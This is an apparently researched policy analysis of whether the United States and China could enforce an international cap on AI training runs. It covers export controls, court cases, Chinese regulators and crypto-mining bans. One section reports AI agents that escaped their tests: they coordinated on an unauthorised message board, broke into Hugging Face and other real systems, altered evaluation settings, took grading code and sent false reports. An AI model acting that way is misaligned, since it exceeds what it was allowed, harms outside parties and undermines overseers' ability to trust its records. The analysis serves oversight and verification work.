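Routine licensing did not uncover either scheme. When the first specific accusations arrived, officials in Oslo and Bonn checked the suspect's licence file, where a dishonest exporter was least likely to have left evidence. A government checking a tip about an AI laboratory should start with evidence the laboratory did not produce, such as the electricity company's records or a count of the chips in the building.

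Japan and West Germany, like the international courts, also moved far too slowly to stop a 150-day training run.

The United States had unusual advantages in both cases. It had its own intelligence and regular access to ministers, and it could threaten to close a huge market to Toshiba. A rival with fewer contacts and less trade might have heard nothing, or been ignored. Allied governments were slow to believe even the United States, and they would probably be more suspicious of accusations from a rival.

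### Does reform show that a state is reliable?

A defender of these governments could say that the system worked in the end, because a trader, a newspaper and foreign officials exposed the companies, prosecutors took them to court and legislators changed the rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* found much tighter enforcement in Japan a year after the scandal. B should give this some weight, since a government that punishes its own exporters at real cost is a better partner than one that protects them, and companies that saw Toshiba lose a year of trade have reason to be careful.

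West Germany's record gives little reason for optimism about reform. Its 1984 reform, which followed the Iraqi scandal, did not stop the exports to Rabta, and the reforms after Rabta may not have been enough either. In the Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), opposition members of parliament asked about three Germans who had allegedly used a network of firms to send control systems to Libya between 1990 and 1993. The systems belonged to the same family as the one in the Rabta case, and the members said that Libya could use them in another poison gas plant, at Tarhuna. If the allegation is right, the deliveries began within about a year of the Rabta scandal. Each reform addressed the methods that investigators had just discovered, and exporters could look for new ones.

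Reform also comes after the damage. A country's partners may be able to tolerate that if it sells a few machines it shouldn't have, because they can expect better behaviour next time. The prospect of later reform is much less reassuring if a single hidden training run could give A a lasting lead.

The evidence is biased because historians can study only the schemes that came to light. Kumagai might have kept quiet if his employer had not dismissed him. If one such scheme in five is discovered, two known cases imply about eight unknown ones, but nobody knows the true rate. The American experience suggests that the discovery rate was low before enforcement expanded. In the early 1980s the US customs service increased the number of inspectors checking for illegal technology exports from four to 400. By June 1985, Wicken reports, they had handled more than 4,000 cases and seized goods worth $274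 million.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because scandals attract researchers, while exporters who obeyed the rules or gave up a sale for fear of prosecution leave few records. West Germany alone sent out about 15 million export shipments a year, so two notorious cases cannot establish that most of its companies were dishonest or its controls useless, but they show that a friendly, law-abiding government can miss the few shipments its partners care about most.

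## What the United States government can make its AI companies do

In the 1980s the United States pressed its allies to control their exporters. Several of the leading AI developers are now American, so a rival considering an AI agreement would have similar questions about whether Washington can control them. If country A is the United States, American officials could stop the 20,000-chip run only if they had the legal power to do so, knew the run was happening, and were willing to act against the company. They may well meet one of these conditions without the others. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide, but later that summer officials relied heavily on companies to tell them how AI agents had broken into outside computers.

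### Powers already available

The quickest tool is export control law, which requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department can write general rules or impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reported testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve such letters. But export law depends on technology crossing a border or reaching a foreign national, so it would give the government little power over American engineers training a model in Texas for American customers.

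The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Congress wrote the act to increase production, whereas a training cap would restrict it. The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so he could perhaps stop a forbidden training run by ordering a cloud provider to reserve its chips for other work. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the early Cold War, and a company would surely challenge such an order in court.

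Officials can also use the act to gather information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered companies to report powerful models and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations for a training run, the same as the cap in the example, and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. The 20,000 chips in the example could perform perhaps 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at full rated speed, so their owner would not have had to report them. The training run would have passed its threshold, but the government would probably have learned of it only from the developer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

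As a customer, the government can refuse to buy from a company or stop contractors from using its products in government work. This hurts a developer with large federal contracts, but it would not affect a start-up that rented 20,000 chips and sold only to private customers.

A new statute would be the firmest basis for a cap, because Congress could require companies to register their data centres, meter them and open them to inspection. Congress had not passed such a statute by early December 2026.

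### Constitutional limits

The Constitution would not prevent Congress from capping training runs, but it limits how officials could enforce the cap. Inspectors would need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a data centre, as they do at a chemical plant. Records have some protection too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that opened cloud providers' customer accounts to inspectors would probably have to give the providers that chance, and resolving an objection could take up part of a 150-day training run.

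The First Amendment makes it harder for the government to control what researchers publish than what they compute. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A ban on publishing a training method would face the same argument. A limit on arithmetic operations should be easier to defend because it regulates an industrial activity. The First Amendment also bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them, which became important in 2026.

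The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A general cap is probably not a taking, even if it ruins a developer's plans, because courts rarely treat ordinary business regulation as a taking. Seizing chips from an owner who had broken no law would be a taking, and showing a company's secrets to foreign inspectors might be. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. The compensation requirement makes enforcement more expensive but does not make it unlawful.

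A treaty with B would add little power by itself. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce a treaty until Congress implements it, unless the treaty was written to take effect automatically. After the *Bond* case, the implementing statute would also have to state its reach clearly. A political understanding like those between Trump and Xi needs no Senate vote, but it gives officials no new power over any company.

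### From voluntary access to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The Treasury and two security agencies were to design a classified test of hacking ability. If a model scored above a threshold, its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical order with a 90-day period because he feared it would stifle innovation.

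Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The company had recently released two versions of the same underlying model, Mythos 5 for selected organisations and Fable 5, which had more safety filters, for general use. Amazon then warned officials about a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its filters. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

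The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, abroad or in the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of the regulations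 Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the decision. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure for controls on emerging technologies and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the department's letter. Anthropic negotiated, so its compliance does not show that the department would have won in court.

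On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls on Fable 5 as well, and the company restored access worldwide. It promised to give federal reviewers its future frontier models before release.

A rival state could take some reassurance from these 18 days. The government acted quickly against one of the country's most valuable companies and accepted the disruption to customers, including allies who had been using the models for cyber defence. But Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove notes that it relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A small company with neither concern might have gone to court or hidden its work.

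The letter, however, restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next one, and the cap would cover training. Another weakness is how the government gets its information. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call, but he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had warned officials. If Amazon's warning did prompt the evaluation, officials learned about the jailbreak from a company that happened to find it and chose to tell them. B would also have had no published criteria for deciding whether the risk was gone. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

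### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Another dispute tested whether officials could make a company do something it had refused to do. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to this. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

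Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, which led to lawsuits in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But she did not believe the Pentagon genuinely feared sabotage, partly because Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential and the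 Pentagon had kept negotiating with it after the ban. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. It upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had stayed within his statutory and constitutional authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the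 Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what can count as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. He found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed a panel that sided with the executive.

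Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes, but officials cannot be sure how far they may go in punishing a company. A general rule would be a safer way to enforce an AI agreement than a measure aimed at one developer, because a developer that had publicly opposed the cap could call the measure retaliation. Delay could matter as much as the final judgment. The California court first blocked the Pentagon's measures on 27 March, four weeks after Trump's order, and the Washington ruling came nearly six months later. If a judge suspended an order to halt the 20,000-chip run for that long, the company could finish the run.

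In this dispute, the government was punishing a developer for keeping limits on the military use of AI, so B cannot assume that American pressure on companies will always favour restraint.

### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

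Other developers had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

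These incidents became known largely because companies investigated and published them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. No general federal rule required the company to report those concerns. California requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, but those reports go to a state office, while the federal government would have to answer to B.

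Companies can also report incidents late. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune and The Business Times. In October the administration's AI task force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

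A hidden training run would be harder to notice than a break-in. Hugging Face had reason to investigate an intrusion and its own records to work from, but a training run on rented chips has no obvious victim who would start an investigation.

The incidents also complicate verification, because a company may not fully control what happens on its own computers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research machines, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Inspectors enforcing a cap would rely on similar machines for records of how much compute each job had used. If agents can alter such records, a developer could submit a false declaration without any employee lying.

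### An accord without penalties

The Hugging Face attack helped produce the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority to prevent hacking, hire outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

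The accord originally contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and is to aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

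The accord's dates make it somewhat more useful to a rival, who can at least ask in January whether all six companies have hired auditors. But each company can meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign, although either might be the first to see a forbidden run.

The task force began a 120-day review on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is building the system developers will use to give early warning of breaches and hacks. He also wrote the memorandum that justified Anthropic's blacklisting, so developers may hesitate to report mistakes to him. A reporting law with clear deadlines and some protection for companies that report promptly would depend less on developers' trust in a particular official.

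### Three bills before Congress

Congress could fill many of these gaps. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Origin | Main difference | Weakness as a way to enforce a training cap |
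|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill of July 2026, since revised by Lori Trahan | Relies on evaluation and disclosure | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before release of an advanced model | The developer has already trained the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Puts government evaluators inside companies and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

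The FRONTIER Act began as the part on frontier developers in a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it harmful overall. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes its main requirements as independent audits and transparency reports.

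Supporters disagree with other experts about who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, favours a competitive market of independent verifiers. Discussing a similar proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that a review requirement works only if the government's testing centre can keep up with every release. B would probably trust government assessors more if it suspected a company, and private assessors more if it suspected the government.

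The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a cap would need, because evaluators working inside a company could notice a large run before it ended. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, also lists civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028, and Trump has opposed federal AI legislation. All three proposals concentrate on frontier developers, so a smaller company with 20,000 chips could fall outside them, depending on the final definitions.

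### Would nationalization make a promise firmer?

If the government owned the laboratories, it could in principle order them to comply. The Cairo Review places nationalization at the far end of a range of controls, after reporting and security rules, access restrictions and classified work. It describes outright seizure as unlikely unless there is a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous jump in capability that regulators discover too late. The administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump has expressed interest in public stakes in AI laboratories.

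A president could not simply take over an AI laboratory. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. Compensating the owners would also be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, roughly a seventh of annual federal spending, and the government would have to buy several such companies.

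If the United States ran a laboratory as a government agency, B would have an easier legal case because the laboratory's training runs would be acts of the United States. Officials could no longer say that a private company had deceived them. Owning shares in the laboratory would not have the same effect. Running it as an agency would also let the government install meters and admit foreign inspectors without arguing with an owner about warrants or trade secrets.

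The main drawback of nationalization is that the government would benefit directly from breaking the cap. When a private developer exceeds the cap, the developer gains the revenue, and its government might still prefer to stop it. If a state laboratory did so, the forbidden model would belong to the people responsible for enforcement, and secrecy rules might prevent the laboratory's staff from warning anyone. Nationalization therefore reduces the risk of involuntary defection but probably increases the risk of voluntary defection. B might also see nationalization as preparation for an arms race.

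Ownership does not guarantee control, as the Norwegian government found with Kongsberg. Nationalizing the largest laboratories would also do nothing about a smaller company that rented chips elsewhere. Mandatory reporting and inspection of private companies would give B much of the benefit of nationalization at far lower cost, and B would have less reason to fear the American government itself.

### Abrupt power and missing routine

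Suppose the United States accepts the cap and a little-known American company starts the 20,000-chip run in January 2027, before Congress has passed any of the three bills. The company has signed no accord and has no federal contracts. No general federal rule requires it to declare the run, so officials may not learn of it unless an employee, a cloud provider or B tells them. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but its main job is to control exports, and it has no programme to audit domestic training runs.

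If B supplies the address in the sixth week, the Commerce Department could send a letter within days. A company with foreign engineers or overseas customers would then have to reorganise its work, and might give up. If the company had no foreign engineers or overseas customers, officials would have to persuade it, or try an untested reading of the Defense Production Act and defend it in court while the chips kept running.

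If the violator were one of the six signatories, officials would already know its executives and could threaten its contracts, product releases and share price. They could probably stop the training run quickly, even on doubtful legal grounds. An American promise is therefore fairly credible when B can name the company, but much less so when nobody knows which company to watch. B should press Washington for a law requiring companies to declare every large training run, which would make the promise more credible than another demonstration that the president can shut down a famous model.

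## What the Chinese government can make its AI companies do

If country A is China, officials in Beijing could easily find a power to use against the 20,000-chip run. They can act by administrative order without going to court, and few companies would sue them afterwards. But they might not hear of the run in time, because the officials closest to the data centre may prefer not to report it.

### Filings, summonses and reviews

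The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps a register of AI services. Providers must file if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The company files its algorithm with the CAC's central office and its generative service with the provincial office, a process that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek, a private laboratory, was already on the list, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

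The filing requirement gives the CAC leverage over any company that wants Chinese customers. It would do little to enforce a training cap, because it applies only when a company offers a service to the public. A laboratory could break the cap without filing anything if it used the model only for its own research. The CAC's later checks also seem to focus on what users see. In July 2026 it announced the first results of an investigation involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) classifies as content moderation.

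The CAC can also summon managers and order products off the market. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly relaying customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven. It then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, another private laboratory, because it feared that sensitive user data had reached an American company. *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that officials questioned executives and staff at both companies' offices. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

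The CAC acted within two weeks, but only after a foreign company had published the evidence. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million relayed exchanges between December 2025 and August 2026, more than 151 million of them by Alibaba. Either Chinese regulators had missed this traffic or they had noticed it and let it continue. According to Sputnik, American agencies suggested two days before Anthropic's report that Beijing may have known, and China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as a smear.

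Officials used a security review of foreign investment to take a more drastic step against the sale of Manus, a company with Chinese roots that makes an AI agent. Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a review the next month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. On 27 April 2026 it prohibited the deal and told the parties to unwind it. It announced the decision in a one-line statement, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, considers this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under rules dating from 2021.

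Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of a company based abroad after Meta had begun using the company's technology. But Meta had announced the purchase, and no company would announce a forbidden training run. A review that takes more than three months would not end until most of the run's 150 days had passed.

### Influence inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and Chinese company law requires companies to let these organisations operate. A party organisation's power depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise such as China Telecom, which runs data centres and trains models, the party chooses the top managers, and its committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party organisation is supposed to see that the company obeys the law, but the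 founders normally still choose the managers and decide what research to do.

A party secretary at DeepSeek or Moonshot could pass on an order to stop a training run, and might warn officials about one. But a private company's party secretary is often an employee or even an executive, whose income depends on the company's success, so B should not assume that a party organisation works like a resident inspector.

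The state has also bought small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In April 2021 a company backed by a CAC fund and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can read board papers and raise objections, which is much more than a 1% shareholder normally gets. However, the seat covers only that subsidiary, and ByteDance could train a model through another one. Other Chinese laboratories may not have such a shareholder.

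Officials can also influence AI companies through money and computing power. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises central state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest more in compute, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services and national monitoring of compute. A start-up that trains on a state-owned cluster can lose access if it disobeys, and the cluster's operator can see how many chips the start-up uses. A private company with its own data centre is less exposed to this pressure.

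Since early 2026 Beijing has also required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before travelling abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. By September some executives' spouses and children needed permission too. As 정 (2026) points out in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the staff of state-owned companies. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

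These limits would make it harder for a team to take its methods abroad after officials shut down a run. They would also make team members reluctant to defy an order, or to tell foreigners about a run the government had approved.

### Why Beijing may not know

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has its own interests. Beijing relies on provinces, provinces rely on cities, and cities rely on companies. Suppose a company, a city and a province each pass on bad news 80% of the time. The losses compound, so the central government would hear about only 51% of problems.

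Political scientists have studied these gaps under the name "fragmented authoritarianism". In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg examined energy decisions, including those about oil and the Three Gorges dam, and found that authority below the top leaders was divided among many bodies that had to bargain with one another. For instance, a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. The top leaders can settle a dispute only if they learn of it and have time.

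The rules on AI chips show the same division. The NDRC approves purchases of certain Nvidia chips, the CAC raises security objections and customs officers decide what enters the country. These bodies serve conflicting policies, since keeping foreign chips out helps chipmakers such as Huawei but hurts AI developers. A training cap would need one office with authority over all of them. Otherwise a company could tell each agency that another had approved its plans.

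Local governments have reasons to protect local companies. Officials want growth and prestige, and some cities have invested directly in the companies. In March 2025 the AI developer Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A city that reported such a company for breaking the cap would damage its own investment.

China's campaign against air pollution shows the risk of relying on meters. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings, and a court later sent several of them to prison. Some local governments in northern China delayed enforcement to protect their factories until Beijing sent inspection teams that did not depend on local governments. A Chinese AI inspectorate should probably be independent of local governments too, with its own staff and electricity readings.

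Beijing may also choose not to monitor its AI companies closely. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can compel a private laboratory more easily than Washington can, but heavy control might drive away the researchers and slow the experiments that made the laboratory useful. Chinese leaders passed a law in 2025 to reassure private companies of their place in the economy. They might therefore accept vague reports from a successful developer even if they could demand better ones.

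### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is a useful test because miners, like AI companies, fill buildings with specialised chips. Bitcoin miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and analysts can use the solutions to estimate the hashrate, the total computing power working on the puzzle worldwide. This total does not depend on where miners say they are.

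The hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share before the crackdown. Country shares are less certain. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated them in *Bitcoin mining* (2022) from the internet addresses of miners who used a few large mining pools, which are services that combine miners' work. The more recent figures come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to a mining-services company, and are reported in Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

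| Date | China's recorded share of global hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| July and August 2021 | Effectively zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | About 14% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% |

The initial fall was real, because the world total also fell in June. Miners who hid behind foreign internet addresses would not have reduced that total, so a great many Chinese machines must have stopped.

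The zero for July and August is much less believable. As the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out, miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for more than a fifth of the world's mining in a single month. It thinks many kept mining behind foreign proxy servers, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. Rauchs took the 20% recovery in hashrate over July and August as a sign that miners had moved their machines abroad, but some of the machines behind that recovery had probably restarted in China.

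China's share later fell from 22.3% in September 2021 to 12% in 2026, but its computing power rose from about 30 exahashes per second to about 120 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle). Electricity use and floor space have not necessarily quadrupled, because newer machines make far more guesses for the same electricity and the two organisations use different methods. Even so, China's industry was still the third largest in the world five years after Beijing banned it.

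Officials return to the problem from time to time. In December 2025 they shut down mining sites in Xinjiang, which took about 13% of China's capacity offline by Philpot's estimate, but he thinks most operators moved instead of quitting. Local officials' protection of miners was part of the difficulty from the beginning. Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity and had officials falsify statistics to hide its activities. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The sentence will have frightened other officials, but Xiao had protected the company for about four years.

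A large training run is harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine. Miners can scatter their machines over small sites with off-grid power, because each machine works alone. The 20,000 chips in the example would normally need fast connections to one another and perhaps 30 megawatts of electricity, which a grid company would notice. But a single hidden run is enough to break the cap, while a mining ban can achieve much of its purpose even if some miners carry on.

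### Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips

Much Chinese regulation consists of informal instructions that officials give in meetings or by telephone and rarely publish. The best-documented recent examples concern chips from Nvidia, the American company whose products most Chinese developers prefer for training.

In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export limits, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid it. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

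Chinese companies appear to have obeyed the guidance almost completely, but it was not the only reason their H20 purchases fell. The US government had blocked H20 sales between April and July, and some of the earlier purchases were probably stockpiling. Companies also had alternatives, such as the chips they already owned and data centres abroad.

The more powerful H200 is a better test, because demand for it was strong and the United States had agreed to its sale. In January 2026 Chinese officials approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Reuters report in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). But Nvidia had delivered none by May, according to DIGITIMES's *US clears Nvidia’s H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no*. In July Beijing was planning to make companies state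 how many chips they wanted and why, and might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) adds that this was less than half of what the companies had asked for.

*China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August. These 20,000 chips were about 5% of the purchases reportedly approved in January. Nvidia had some 500,000 more in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. Some of China's richest companies had therefore waited more than half a year for chips they badly wanted and could afford.

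Their patience is good evidence that Beijing can control large purchases from a single foreign supplier, but weaker evidence that the buyers obey willingly, because customs officers could stop the chips at the border whatever the buyers thought of the policy. Border controls do not apply to a training run on chips already inside China. At the speed assumed in the example, ByteDance's 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days without further import permission.

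The approvals could still help to enforce a cap, since the NDRC now has applications showing which companies wanted H200s and for what purpose. It could use them to build a chip register, though the register would omit older stocks, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips. Chinese inspectors would also find it harder to see what Chinese companies are training on chips outside the mainland. Officials have told companies that they may use H200s in Hong Kong, and Goel reports that Beijing wants them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

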